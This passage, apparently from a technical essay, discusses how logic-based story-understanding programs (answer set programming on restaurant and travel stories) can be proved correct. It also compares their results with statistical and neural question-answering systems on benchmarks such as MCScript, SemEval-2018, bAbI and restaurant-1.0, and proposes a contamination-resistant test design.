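         She has walked to the counter (8)       default
            She has served the soup (7)          text
   She intends all 11 actions                    rule
   Nothing makes actions 8 to 11 impossible      absence
```

Each line is correct by the program's standards. In the text she serves the soup, a waitress normally goes on to fetch the bill, and nothing prevents her from picking it up. But the program has no rule that would make her stop once the customer has paid.

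Zhang and colleagues know about this error and still prefer the simpler theory for waiters. It runs faster and can handle several customers at once. Of their 40 stories, 27.5% require several customers, while only 15% need a waiter or other secondary character with goals. The simpler theory is also much easier to inspect, because it has six rules and the newer theory has 111. But someone could read all six rules and check every line of the trace without finding anything wrong.

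The best clue is that the trace omits the two story details that matter most to a human reader, Nicole's payment and her remark about the bill. Deleting the payment from the logic form would leave the trace unchanged, and the answer would still be "yes".

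## Proving an answer correct for a whole class of stories

In the story where Nicole is in a hurry, the solver makes no mistake. It returns a genuine answer set of rules that are wrong about waitresses. For a story-understanding program, "correct" can mean three things:

| Kind of correctness | What has to agree | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Solver correctness | The solver's output and the definition of an answer set | Recheck the output, or check a proof that the solver wrote down |
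| Model correctness | The program and a formal model of how actions change the world | Prove a theorem |
| Reader agreement | The program's answer and the answer a competent reader would give | Ask readers |

Solver correctness and model correctness can be proved because each compares two formal objects, but no axioms define what competent readers would answer, so agreement with readers can't be proved. Even a formal theory of readers would have to be checked by observing real ones.

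### Checking what the solver returns

Rechecking a single answer set of a normal program against its reduct is quick, and the checker can be far simpler than the solver because it doesn't have to search. The checker works on a version of the program in which specific values replace the variables, so the software that produces this version needs a separate check.

Rechecking all seven answer sets for the free soup would still leave open whether there is an eighth in which Nicole pays. To rule that out, one can again add the constraint that discards every answer set with a "no":

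```
:- answer(occur(pay(nicole, b)), no).
```

If the new program has no answer set, the original program has none without a "no". So the evidence has to show that a program has no answer set, and a solver can supply it as a certificate, a list of small steps that ends in a contradiction. Take this program:

```
customer_paid :- not owner_paid.
owner_paid :- not customer_paid.
paid :- customer_paid.
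paid :- owner_paid.
```

To confirm that `paid` is in every answer set, we add the constraint `:- paid.` and look for a contradiction:

1. `customer_paid` is false. Otherwise it would yield `paid`, which the constraint forbids.
2. `owner_paid` is false, for the same reason.
3. Since `owner_paid` is false, the program's opening rule yields `customer_paid`, which contradicts line 1.

A checker can verify each line using the program and the lines above it, regardless of how the solver found it. Real certificates can have millions of lines, but checking them is just as mechanical.

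A certificate needs an extra kind of line to deal with circular support. The rules `paid :- receipt.` and `receipt :- paid.` have no answer set once we add a constraint that `paid` must hold. But if we read the rules as ordinary logical implications, both statements can be true, so no contradiction follows. The certificate therefore has to include a line saying that neither statement has support from outside the pair, so both are false. A checker can confirm this by looking at every rule with either statement in its head. ASP-DRUPE, a certificate format from 2019, covers such steps.

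Certificates can be very long. Deciding whether a normal program has no answer set is coNP-complete. If every normal program with no answer set had a short certificate that was easy to check, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. For programs with "or" in the heads of rules, even checking whether a single candidate is an answer set is coNP-complete.

In the restaurant program, consistency-restoring rules let the solver assume an interference when it can't find an answer set otherwise, which can produce a false counterexample. Suppose the menu in the ordinary soup story also lists miso, and someone checks that the waitress requested lentil soup by adding a constraint that discards the accounts in which she did. The solver can then find an answer set by assuming two interferences. The waitress mishears "lentil" as "miso", the cook mishears "miso" as "lentil", and the right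 soup arrives. The check therefore finds an account in which she requested miso, although it isn't an answer set of the original program. To prevent this, one has to forbid interferences before adding the constraint, which is justified because the original run needed none.

For the story in which miso soup arrives, a full check of either explanation requires both the reduct check and a certificate that the program has no answer set without an interference. The certificate is needed because assuming an interference is justified only if no such answer set exists.

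All of this evidence concerns one question about one story. A certificate for the answer about Nicole's free soup doesn't show that an answer is correct for a story in which a friend pays for Dan's pizza.

### A formal model of how actions change the world

To prove that a program is right about many stories, one needs something to compare it with. The usual choice is a transition diagram, a map of all the states the world can be in, with arrows for the actions that lead from one state to another. Gelfond and Morales, in *Encoding Conformant Planning in A-Prolog* (2004), describe such diagrams in an action language called AL. It has three kinds of statement, illustrated here with a bill:

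```
pay causes paid.
done if paid.
impossible pay if paid.
```

The line with `causes` is a causal law, which gives a direct effect of an action. The line `done if paid` is a state constraint, which every state has to satisfy. The last line gives a condition under which nobody can perform the action. Causal laws can have conditions too, as in `pay causes paid if has_cash`.

A state assigns true or false to every fluent and satisfies all the state constraints. An arrow for action *a* leads from state σ₁ to state σ₂ exactly when *a* is possible in σ₁ and

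σ₂ = Cn(E(*a*, σ₁) ∪ (σ₁ ∩ σ₂)).

Here E(*a*, σ₁) is the set of direct effects of the action in σ₁, and σ₁ ∩ σ₂ is the set of facts that stay the same. Cn adds everything that follows from them by the state constraints. σ₂ appears on both sides of the equation, so one has to guess it and then check the guess, much as with answer sets.

Suppose the bill is unpaid, Nicole isn't done with payment and the soup is on the table, so σ₁ = {-paid, -done, soup}. She pays. Here are three guesses for σ₂:

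| Guess for σ₂ | Effects plus what stays the same | After applying the state constraint | Arrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {paid, done, soup} | {paid, soup} | {paid, done, soup} | yes |
| {paid, done, -soup} | {paid} | {paid, done} | no |
| {-paid, -done, soup} | {paid, -paid, -done, soup} | contradiction | no |

In the middle row, the soup disappears without a cause. The equation rules this out, so it has the same effect as the inertia rule.

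Lierler and colleagues draw the whole diagram for the story in which Ann goes to the room and Michael leaves it. It has four states and five arrows:

| State before | Action | State after |
|---|---|---|
| Only Michael is in the room | Ann enters | Both are in the room |
| Only Michael is in the room | Michael leaves | Neither is in the room |
| Only Michael is in the room | Ann enters as Michael leaves | Only Ann is in the room |
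| Both are in the room | Michael leaves | Only Ann is in the room |
| Neither is in the room | Ann enters | Only Ann is in the room |

Only one path through the diagram fits the story. It starts with Michael alone and passes through the state with both him and Ann. This path gives the answers. To the question of how many people were in the room when Ann walked in, Lierler and colleagues answer "at least one", since the story doesn't rule out others.

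The method translates the diagram and the story into a logic program in which each answer set corresponds to a path that fits the story. Model correctness requires this correspondence in both directions. If an answer set matches no path, the program includes an impossible course of events, and a question with a definite answer may look open. If a path has no answer set, the program leaves out a possible one. The answer might then be "no" in every answer set even though Nicole could have paid, so missing paths are the bigger danger for anyone who relies on definite answers.

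### Two theorems and their conditions

Gelfond and Morales prove results of this type for conformant planning, the task of finding a plan that works even though some facts about the initial situation are unknown. In their example, one of several packages contains a bomb. Dunking a package in a toilet disarms any bomb inside and clogs the toilet, and flushing unclogs it. With two packages and one toilet, the plan "dunk one, flush, dunk the other" works whichever package contains the bomb.

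They translate an action description, a partial description of the initial state and a goal into a logic program. A solution is a sequence of actions that is possible and reaches the goal from every initial state that fits the description. They state two theorems about the program:

- Soundness: if no state constraint has more than one fluent in its condition, the actions in any answer set form a solution.
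- Completeness: if there are no state constraints and no causal law has a condition, the program finds a solution of the chosen length whenever there is one.

The bomb problem meets both sets of conditions, so if the program finds no plan of up to ten steps, none exists. Gelfond and Morales then change the plumbing so that toilet 2 is clogged whenever toilet 1 is, which adds one state constraint with one fluent in its condition. The soundness theorem still applies but the completeness theorem does not, so a failed search no longer proves that no plan exists.

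The conditions are there for a reason. Consider these causal laws:

```
settle causes paid if has_cash.
settle causes paid if -has_cash.
```

Nicole settles the bill in cash if she has any, and otherwise by card. Either way the bill ends up paid, so settling it is a solution even if nobody knows whether she has cash. Gelfond and Morales's program misses this solution. It applies a causal law only when the law's condition is known to hold, and here neither condition is known to hold. Its answers are still sound, but it can't reason by cases about the unknown fact.

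The limit on state constraints keeps outcomes unique. Without it, a story can have more than one. Suppose Nicole and Dan are sitting on two chairs and a waiter takes one away. One constraint makes Dan stand if only one chair is left and Nicole is sitting, and another makes Nicole stand if only one chair is left and Dan is sitting. Each constraint has two fluents in its condition. The equation for σ₂ then has two solutions, one with Nicole still sitting and one with Dan still sitting.

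The restaurant knowledge base breaks this limit because Inclezan and colleagues define "satiated and out" by a rule with two fluents in its condition. They therefore can't simply apply the 2004 theorem. Their program may still be sound, since staying within the limit is sufficient for soundness but not necessary.

Gelfond and Morales also extend soundness to programs with extra constraints on the plan. One could use such constraints to fix the plan to a story's actions and make "the bill is paid" the goal. If the program had an answer set, the story's events would certainly lead to a paid bill. This would give provably correct answers about the effects of known actions, but it wouldn't supply the actions a story leaves out.

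### Travel stories

A theory that adds actions the story leaves out is harder to compare with a diagram. *Building a Commonsense Theory of Travel* (Gelfond, 2004) presents rules for trips in which one event normally triggers another. If a trip leaves Boston for Baghdad and the story mentions no stops, the rules imply that it arrives in Baghdad. The arrival is an unstated event, like Nicole's payment.

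Exceptions can override these defaults. One trip in his examples has a detailed itinerary with stops in Rome and Berlin. If it stops in Paris instead, the rules treat this as an emergency and infer nothing further, so the trip stays in Paris until the story mentions a departure. A second trip, from Boston to Baghdad without a detailed itinerary, also stops in Paris, but the rules infer that it continues.

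Gelfond reports that the program gives correct results on several test histories, then asks how to demonstrate its correctness "for reasonable histories". He suspects that the program doesn't fit any action language, because some of its defaults take priority over others and because its definition of an emergency stop depends on whether the story reported the stop, not just on whether it happened. A transition diagram can't show this distinction, because its arrows represent events, not reports of events.

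The 2018 restaurant program makes the same distinction. Its rule for a closed restaurant makes the customer's activity futile if somebody *observes* that the restaurant is closed. Anyone who wanted to prove the program correct would have to add observations to the formal model or show that they make no difference.

Gelfond also asks whether adding travellers to a theory of trips already proven correct would leave its conclusions about trips unchanged. If so, one could prove a large program correct module by module. But additions can change earlier conclusions. In the miso soup story, a proof that the cook didn't prepare lentil soup would have failed once Zhang and colleagues added their rule that lets the waitress pick up the wrong soup.

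The definition of the class of stories also has to include conditions that are easy to overlook. *Commonsense Theory of Travel*, a program file on the same subject, contains the story "John took the plane from Paris to Baghdad" and the question of whether John is in Baghdad. The length of the time line has to be set by hand. The program answers "yes" with four steps, but with two the run would end while John was in the air, and the same rules would give "no". A theorem about this program would therefore have to require a long enough time line. According to a comment in the file, the correctness of some question-answering methods "can only be demonstrated with the help of such theories", meaning theories of action.

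For their method of proof, Inclezan and colleagues refer to Todorova and Gelfond's *Toward Question Answering in Travel Domains* (2012). Lierler and colleagues write that its system handles texts in a controlled language built around verbs of motion and concentrates on hard questions that involve counting. The manuscript's longer title on the Knowledge Representation Lab's *Papers* page mentions the locations of participants and the sizes of groups. The chapter appears in the volume *Correct Reasoning* and, according to Schweitzer Online's listing for the book, starts with "complete travel stories". It then turns to stories with uncertainty about who belongs to a group, the identity of objects in the initial situation, and how many people moved.

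Counting calls for carefully defined classes of stories. In "Five students flew to Paris, and so did John," five people flew if John is one of the students, and six if he isn't. A program that is provably correct for stories where everyone's group is known could still be wrong about this one.

Todorova's dissertation, *Answering questions about dynamic domains from natural language using ASP*, presents MQA, a system it describes as "capable of giving provably correct answers". Texts and questions have to be written in MCL, a controlled language with a limited grammar and vocabulary. MQA translates them into a logic form, adds background knowledge missing from the text and reasons with ASP. The abstract calls the result "the correct and expected answer". A proof can establish that an answer is correct relative to a formal model, but only people can establish that it is what they expect.

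A controlled language helps with proofs because its designers can assign each sentence exactly one logic form. The translation is then part of the language's definition, so a theorem can start from the sentences. With ordinary English, a theorem can only start from the logic form, so it doesn't cover translation errors. Lierler and colleagues gave up the controlled language to handle more kinds of text. Inclezan and colleagues built on the Lierler group's translation method, so any theorem about the 2018 program would cover pairs of logic forms and questions, not the "text-question pairs" that Inclezan and colleagues mention.

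They also don't define any class of such pairs, state a theorem or give a proof. In that sentence, they only predict that somebody could supply all three.

### A small proof

Here is an example of such a proof, for an invented five-rule program that is far simpler than the 2018 program.

```
holds(paid, T+1) :- occurs(pay(P), T).                       % R1
holds(paid, T+1) :- holds(paid, T), not -holds(paid, T+1).   % R2
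occurs(pay(customer), T+1) :- occurs(eat, T),
                              not holds(paid, T+1).          % R3
yes :- occurs(pay(customer), T).                             % R4
no  :- not yes.                                              % R5
```

R1 makes the bill paid once anyone pays it, and R2 is the inertia rule. R3 makes the customer pay one step after eating unless the bill has been paid by then. R4 and R5 determine the answer to "Did the customer pay?"

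The class contains every story that consists of facts of the form `occurs(A, T)`, on a time line of any length that extends beyond the last event, and that meets three conditions:

- Somebody other than the customer pays at some step s.
- The customer doesn't eat before step s.
- No fact reports that the customer pays.

Eating takes one step, so the second condition means the other person pays before the meal is over. The story may contain any other events, such as a phone call or a thunderstorm. There are infinitely many such stories, so testing could not cover them all.

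The claim is that, for every story in the class, the program has exactly one answer set, and it contains `no`.

First, let M be any answer set. Induction on the steps shows that the bill is paid in M at every step after s. R1 makes it paid at step s+1. If it is paid at any step t after s, R2 makes it paid at t+1, because no rule or fact yields `-holds(paid, t+1)`.

It follows that the customer never pays. Suppose she paid at some step t. This payment is not among the facts, and everything in an answer set needs support, so R3 must have produced it. R3 requires that she ate at step t−1 and that the bill was not paid at step t. She doesn't eat before step s, so t comes after s. But we have just shown that the bill is paid at every step after s, which is a contradiction. So M contains no payment by the customer, R4 doesn't yield `yes`, and R5 yields `no`.

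This argument would also hold vacuously for a program with no answer sets, so we must also show that one exists. Let M consist of the story's facts, `no`, and `holds(paid, t)` for every step t after the earliest payment. Taking the reduct removes every copy of R3 for a step after the earliest payment. The remaining copies, for earlier steps, apply only if the customer ate before anyone paid, which she didn't. The reduct's least model is therefore M, so M is an answer set.

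It is also the only one. No answer set contains a payment by the customer, so the story's facts determine all the payments, and with them every step at which the bill is paid. ∎

The induction serves the same purpose as inertia in the trace for Nicole's free soup, but it uses s and t instead of particular step numbers, so it covers every possible step.

### Changing one condition

Without the condition about when the customer eats, Nicole could eat at step 4 and Dan could pay the bill at step 6. The proof that the bill stays paid still works, but only covers step 7 onwards. R3 concerns step 5, when nobody has paid yet, so Nicole pays at step 5 and the program answers "yes". Dan then pays the same bill at step 6.

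The proof fails where it uses the order of the meal and the payment, and the failure reveals a defect in R3. A reader of "Nicole enjoyed her soup, and then Dan paid the bill" would conclude that Nicole didn't pay, but R3 makes her pay immediately, regardless of the rest of the story. If Dan had paid at step 4, while she was eating, the bill would have been paid by step 5 and the answer would have been "no".

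The 2018 program leaves more steps in which a later payment could happen, because in the ordinary story Nicole eats at step 20 and doesn't pay until step 27. If the text put the owner's payment after the meal, the solver could still place it before step 27, and Nicole would skip her own. Whether the solver could also place it later depends on whether the knowledge base lets two people pay the same bill, which would have to be established before proving anything about this class of stories.

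A different change breaks the induction itself. Suppose a story can report that a card payment failed, and the program gets a new rule:

```
-holds(paid, T+1) :- occurs(card_declined, T).
```

Dan pays at step 3, the restaurant finds at step 4 that his card has been declined, and Nicole eats at step 5. The bill counts as paid at step 4, but at step 5 the new rule blocks R2. Nicole therefore pays at step 6, and the answer is "yes". This time the answer is sensible, but the old theorem has become too broad. Excluding stories with declined cards from the class could repair it.

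A failed proof can mean that a rule is wrong or that the class of stories is too large, and somebody has to look at the story to find out which.

A proof for the 2018 program would follow the same plan but with many more parts. It would have to show that, after the owner pays, the goal of the payment sub-activity never becomes active again and paying never becomes Nicole's next action, however the solver places the story's events on the longer time line. The class would also have to exclude stories with a second customer, because the existence part could fail for them, as it does when Dan arrives while the waitress is serving Nicole.

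### Letting a machine check the proof

People make mistakes in long proofs, so researchers have built tools to check properties of logic programs automatically. One of these is anthem, which translates a program for the solver clingo into formulas of first-order logic. Vampire, an automatic theorem prover, then tries to prove that the program meets a specification, which a person must also write as formulas. The publication list of UTCS Artificial Intelligence, at the University of Texas at Austin, includes a series of papers on anthem by Vladimir Lifschitz, Patrick Lühne, Torsten Schaub and, in one case, Jorge Fandinno.

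The translation turns "if" into "if and only if". The rule `pays :- ate, not free.` becomes "Nicole pays if and only if she ate and the meal isn't free", provided no other rule has `pays` in its head. This is meant to ensure that nothing is true without a reason, but it fails for circular rules. The pair `paid :- receipt.` and `receipt :- paid.` becomes "paid if and only if receipt", so both can be true even if nothing else supports them.

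The 2020 paper by Fandinno and colleagues therefore deals with tight programs, in which no statement depends on itself through a chain of conditions without `not`. The five-rule program is tight because every such chain in it leads back to earlier steps. The program for the suitcase story by Lierler and colleagues is not tight, because when Michael is holding the suitcase, their rules infer his location from the suitcase's and the suitcase's from his at the same step.

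Even for the five-rule program, a person would probably have to give the prover the key lemma, that a paid bill stays paid, because automatic provers are often poor at guessing what to prove by induction. The 2018 program would need more preparation because it uses consistency-restoring rules, which aren't part of clingo's language.

A 2019 paper in the series concerns strong equivalence. Two programs are strongly equivalent if they have the same answer sets no matter which rules or facts one adds to both. This is the right test for changes to a knowledge base, because every story adds different facts. Compare these one-rule programs:

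```
pays :- not free.
pays.
```

On their own, both programs have the single answer set {pays}. If we add the fact `free.`, the program with the default has the answer set {free} and the other has {free, pays}. They are therefore not strongly equivalent, and they differ in the same way as a default and Mueller's script. Tests on ordinary meals would never reveal this difference. If someone simplified a rule, a proof of strong equivalence would guarantee that the change hadn't affected the answer to any story, including the exceptional ones.

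### Agreement with readers

A tool like anthem can prove that a program meets its specification, but a person has to decide whether the specification is right. Inclezan and colleagues made that decision themselves for the free soup story, writing that the reader "should understand" that Nicole didn't pay. Few people would disagree, but the expected answers for their four example stories come from the people who wrote the program, and the paper reports no test with other readers.

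A simple way to run such a test would be to give the stories to people who have never seen the rules, ask them the same questions, and count how often they agree with the program and with each other. Disagreement among readers would show which questions have no single expected answer. The result would be an estimate with a margin of error, and it would apply only to stories like those in the sample.

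A theorem covers far more stories, but it extends every questionable decision in the encoding to all of them. If we use the five-rule program for free meals and again record each one as a payment by the owner, we can prove in one line that somebody paid the bill in every story in the class, and most readers would disagree each time.

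## Statistical question answering on unstated events

An accuracy score compares a program's answers with those of readers, which a theorem can't do. Inclezan and colleagues remark that questions about unstated events are a problem for statistical systems, and accuracy scores are the obvious way to test this. But neither they nor Zhang and colleagues ran a statistical system on their restaurant stories, and neither team reports an accuracy score for its own program. Zhang and colleagues measure how many types of story their program can handle and how many seconds it takes. The only accuracy score they give for restaurant stories is that of Mueller's script program, which answered 70% of its test questions correctly.

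Zhang and colleagues argue that programs that learn routines from large text collections mostly produce flat sequences of actions without goals, which can't explain why Nicole skips the payment. But this objection applies only to learned scripts, and most question-answering systems of 2018 didn't contain an explicit sequence of events.

### Matching answers to the story

In *MCScript*, Ostermann, Modi and colleagues (2018) tested four methods typical of the time. Their collection has about 2,100 short stories about everyday activities, such as taking a bus or planting a tree, and 13,939 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. For 27% of the questions, the story doesn't contain the answer and the reader needs commonsense knowledge.

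The simplest method picks the answer that shares more words with the story. Suppose the question about the ordinary soup story is "When did Nicole pay?" and the answers are "before she left the restaurant" and "before she ordered the soup". Four words of each answer occur in the story, so the method has to guess. It would also have to guess for "When did Nicole sneeze?", because it never uses the question. It is even less suited to "Did Nicole pay?", because "yes" and "no" have no content to match.

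A sliding-window method ignores the question and compares each answer with every stretch of ten words in the text. It replaces words with vectors so that related words can match as well as identical ones.

The attentive reader, a neural network, does use the question. It turns the question, the answer and each position j in the story into vectors q, a and tⱼ, and computes:

sⱼ = softmaxⱼ(tⱼᵀ Wₐ q + b)

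t = Σⱼ sⱼ tⱼ

p(a) = softmax(tᵀ Wₛ a)

The weights sⱼ determine how much each position contributes to the summary t, and the network scores each answer against this summary. The question affects the result only through these weights. Training sets the matrices Wₐ and Wₛ and the number b. Because the softmax function makes the weights add up to 1, a story with no words about a payment still produces a summary, drawn instead from words about soup, tables and waitresses.

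Guessing would score 50%. Word matching scored 54%, the sliding window 55% and the attentive reader 72%, while people scored 98%. Word matching was at a disadvantage by design, because Ostermann and colleagues had chosen correct answers that shared few words with the story. They list its score as 59% on commonsense questions and 42% on the others, but the total of 54% fits only if the two figures are swapped. Word matching therefore probably did worse than guessing on the commonsense questions, whose answers weren't in the story.

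So far this supports the 2018 remark, but the attentive reader did better on commonsense questions (75%) than on questions answered in the story (71%). Ostermann and colleagues think the model had memorised typical answers. For example, people usually wash their hair in the shower, so a system can answer "where did they wash their hair?" without reading the story.

### When the typical answer is wrong

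The same collection served for a public competition, which Ostermann, Roth and colleagues (2018), in *SemEval-2018 Task 11*, describe. Eleven teams submitted descriptions of their systems, and all but one used neural networks. These are some of the scores:

| System | Commonsense questions | Text-based questions | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanfudao (1st) | 82% | 85% | 76% |
| MITRE (2nd) | 79% | 83% | 76% |
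| ELiRF-UPV (4th) | 82% | 73% | 72% |
| Attentive reader | 75% | 71% | 67% |
| Sliding window | 53% | 56% | 47% |

The best system answered 84% of all questions correctly. Seven of the 11 systems did better on commonsense questions than on text-based ones, so missing information wasn't the main obstacle. Only three teams used a database of commonsense knowledge or scripts, and doing so raised accuracy by at most about one percentage point. One part of the MITRE system, a simple classifier based on word patterns, would have come fourth on its own.

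One question in the collection follows a story about borrowing a library book and asks whether the borrowers had to pay anything. The right answer is "no", as it is for nearly every library story, so a system can learn to associate libraries with not paying. It would learn to associate restaurants with paying in the same way, and would then answer wrongly about the free soup. Mueller's script makes the same mistake, but a person can find the faulty assumption by reading the script, which isn't possible with the statistical system.

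A high overall score can hide this mistake. If customers pay in 95 of 100 restaurant stories, a system that always answers "yes" when asked whether the customer paid scores 95% but gets all five exceptions wrong.

In *MCScript2.0*, Ostermann, Roth and Pinkal (2019) tried to make typical answers less useful. They open with a restaurant example much like Nicole's, in which Rachel mentions a tasty steak and Max asks what she paid. To get questions about unstated events, they had people write questions about particular sentences and then removed those sentences from the stories. They also chose wrong answers that were hard for a simple classifier to reject. Answering about half of the 19,821 questions requires knowledge of everyday routines.

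The best of the three systems they tested scored 67% on these questions and 78% on questions the text answers, against 97% for people overall. It had particular trouble with the order of events, such as whether someone puts the nozzle in the tank before or after filling up with petrol. This is better evidence for the 2018 remark than the earlier collection, but it was soon out of date. Another competition that same year was based on the new collection, and Ostermann, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Commonsense Inference in Natural Language Processing (COIN)*, report that the best system scored 90.6% on the multiple-choice task.

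Even this collection can't settle the question about Nicole. It excludes yes/no questions such as "Did she pay?", and a question such as "When did they put the pan in the oven?" presupposes that they did. The people who supplied the answers couldn't see the removed sentences and inferred what normally happens, so the expected answer is nearly always the routine one.

A logic-based program has also processed stories from the SemEval collection. For *Machine Comprehension Using Commonsense Knowledge*, Wan Mohd Azmi (2018) took an existing translator from English to ASP and improved its handling of time and pronouns because the new stories were more complex. The project compares the result with the system that used the older translator, and discusses the competition's neural systems only as related work.

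### The bAbI tasks

Logic-based programs get their best scores on the bAbI tasks, which Facebook researchers published in 2015. Each of the 20 tasks has 1,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions about very simple stories. In one story, Mary grabs a football, travels to the office and takes an apple there, and the question is what she is carrying.

*Addressing a Question Answering Challenge* (Mitra and Baral, 2016) combines a statistical parser with ASP. The program uses the parser's output to turn each sentence into an event with a time. A learning algorithm then searches for rules that explain the training answers, such as that taking an object starts a period of carrying it and leaving it ends that period. People only have to specify which kinds of statement the rules may contain.

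The program averaged 99.7% over the 20 tasks. The two neural networks in the comparison, a memory network and a dynamic memory network, averaged 93.3% and 93.6%. The largest gap was on finding a route between rooms, where the program scored 100% and the networks scored 36% and 34.5%. Part of this advantage came from rules the program had learned on another task, such as the rule that if the office is east of the hallway, the hallway is west of the office.

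The program scored lower than both networks on only one task, which asks for an animal's colour given the colours of others. It had learned that animals of the same species share a colour, so it returned two answers for a story with yellow and grey frogs. Mitra and Baral compared this rule with the failures and worked out that the expected answer is the colour of the animal mentioned most recently. The memory network got 100%, which they attribute to its searching the story from the end, an order that happened to suit the way the questions were generated.

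Text2ALM, the program by Olson and Lierler, doesn't learn its rules from the tasks. It works in four stages:

1. A translator finds the people, things and events in the story and assigns each verb to a class in VerbNet. "Travelled" and "journeyed" both belong to a class of running and moving verbs.
2. A second component writes a program in the action language ALM. It imports the rules for each verb class from a library, including the rule that someone who moves ends up at the destination.
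3. A tool called CALM translates this program into ASP, and a solver computes what holds at each step.
4. A component written specifically for bAbI recognises the form of the question and looks up the answer.

Olson and Lierler tested seven tasks whose stories are about physical actions. All scores are percentages:

| Task | Memory network | Dynamic memory network | Mitra and Baral's program | Text2ALM |
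|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting fact | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two supporting facts | 100 | 98.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Three supporting facts | 100 | 95.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Three-argument relations | 98 | 99.3 | 100 | 22 |
| Yes/no questions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Counting | 85 | 96.9 | 100 | 96.1 |
| Lists and sets | 91 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 |

The Text2ALM paper reports that the system matched or beat machine learning on six of the seven tasks. This is correct for the memory networks of 2015, but the number drops to five against the dynamic memory network, which was slightly better at counting. The 22% comes from the mistranslated sentences about handing over a football.

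General rules should have an advantage when the wording changes. Olson and Lierler replaced half of the action verbs in the test stories with synonyms, such as "sprinted" for "travelled". After they added two verb classes and corrected a few dictionary entries, Text2ALM scored at least 96% on six tasks and 19% on the one it had failed before. They expect Mitra and Baral's program to fail on verbs missing from its training stories, but they didn't run it or any neural network on the changed stories.

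These results show that explicit rules can beat early neural networks at inferring the consequences of events. They are weak evidence about inferring unstated events, because bAbI stories mention nearly everything that happens. Text2ALM also reasons only forwards. If a monkey in a tree grabs a banana, Text2ALM infers that the banana is in the tree afterwards, but not that it was there when the monkey grabbed it. To infer that Nicole must have received a menu before she ordered, a program must also reason backwards.

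### Language models

Even when a story doesn't mention payment, a large language model has something to match, because its training data include many texts about restaurants, bills and free meals. A leading model of 2026 would very likely answer the original soup question correctly. It is less clear how reliable models are when a story departs from the routine in a way that few texts describe.

*How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) examines a related inference, whether an event reached its end. "Nicole paid the bill" means that she finished paying, while "Nicole was paying the bill when the phone rang" leaves open whether she did. The models were accurate on the typical combination, in which a verb for an event with a natural end appears in the form for completed events. Their accuracy was low on atypical combinations. Larger models were clearly better in only one experiment,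 which asked for open-ended causal inferences.

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) finds that language models' predictions don't reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones. This matters for stories because a sentence can be improbable either because the event couldn't have happened or because people seldom write about it. Nicole's payment in the ordinary story is unlikely to appear in the text only for the second reason. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), however, finds that models' internal representations reflect human judgments of how plausible events are. Both findings can be true if a network represents a distinction that its word probabilities don't show clearly.

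The results on completed events suggest that models do better on typical cases, as the attentive reader did in 2018. But all three studies are from 2025, and developers have since replaced the tested models. None of the studies measures how often a model detects that a routine event didn't happen. They therefore don't justify repeating the 2018 remark about today's models or declaring the problem solved.

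### Stories a model may have seen

Asking a current model about Nicole's free soup would be a weak test of its understanding. Both restaurant papers print the story followed by a note that Nicole did not pay, and Zhang and colleagues put their whole collection on a public website. If a model was trained on public text, its training data may include the story and the answer together. Researchers call this contamination, and it can raise a model's score without improving its understanding.

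The restaurant program has a similar problem, since its developers extended the knowledge base after reading the stories. A fair test needs stories new to both systems.

Changing "Nicole" to "Maria" and the soup to pasta would make recall harder, but a model could still recognise the pattern. It is better to write several versions of a story that differ in one detail and have different answers. For example, the waitress brings the soup and tells Nicole one of the following:

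| What the waitress says | Did Nicole pay for her meal? |
|---|---|
| The soup is hot. | yes |
| The soup is on the house. | no |
| The bread is on the house. | yes |
| A man at the bar has already paid for the soup. | no |

A system that always assumes payment and one that answers "no" whenever "on the house" appears each get two of the four answers right. If a system gets credit only when all four answers are right, both shortcuts score zero, and guessing succeeds one time in 16.

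### The restaurant-1.0 collection

The collection by Zhang and colleagues, restaurant-1.0, is a good starting point for such a test because more than half of its 40 stories contain exceptions:

| Source | Normal | Exception | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube videos | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Google Books | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Project Gutenberg | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mueller's paper | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Written by the researchers | 2 | 11 | 0 |
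| Total | 13 | 22 | 5 |

A variation changes the routine without breaking it, for example by adding a wine tasting. Of the 27 stories that the researchers found rather than wrote, only 11 are normal. This doesn't mean that most restaurant stories are unusual, because the researchers discarded any story with the same events and number of customers as another, which probably removed more normal stories than exceptional ones.

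The collection also excludes stories that mention fewer than two restaurant events, which would be too hard, and stories that omit fewer than three, which would be too easy. Each entry contains the simplified text, its source, its type and a handwritten logic form.

A question generator comes with the collection. For yes/no questions, it uses these two rules:

```
n { query(yes_no(A)) : physical_action(A),
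                       not explicit_in_story(A) } m.
explicit_in_story(A) :- st_hpd(A, B, S).
```

The choice rule selects at least `n` and at most `m` physical actions that the story doesn't mention and turns each into a question. In the free soup example, `pay(nicole, b)` qualifies, so the generator can produce a question about whether Nicole paid. It can also generate questions about when an action happened, who performed it, where a person was at the time and what goal they had.

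However, the generator looks for actions in the logic form and has no access to the English text. The logic form for the free soup example records that the owner paid, so the generator treats the payment as stated and won't ask about it, even though the text doesn't mention it. If the translator missed an event that the text does mention, the generator would treat that event as unstated.

It also produces far more questions with the answer "no" than "yes". Nicole, the waitress and the cook could each walk from any of five places to any of the other four, which makes 60 possible walks. Only five take place in the 2018 program's account of the ordinary story, so a system that answered "no" to every question about these walks would score 92%. The test therefore needs about equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, and more questions that matter to the story.

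The entries don't include answers, so readers who don't know the rules have to supply them. Using the program's own answers as the standard would guarantee it a perfect score.

### A head-to-head test

With these changes, one could compare a logic-based program and a language model directly. The 40 published stories would serve for development. The programmers would then freeze the knowledge base, and other people would write new stories in groups of four like the one about the soup. Several readers would answer each question with "yes", "no" or "the story leaves it open". Questions on which they disagree should not count.

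The logic-based program should run twice, once with handwritten logic forms and once with automatic translation. The handwritten forms test the reasoning alone, but they give the program an advantage, because a person has already worked out that "on the house" means the owner pays. Only the run with automatic translation starts from the same English text as the language model. Comparing the two runs would also show how much accuracy the program loses in translation. (A combined system, in which a language model writes the logic forms, could be a fourth entry.)

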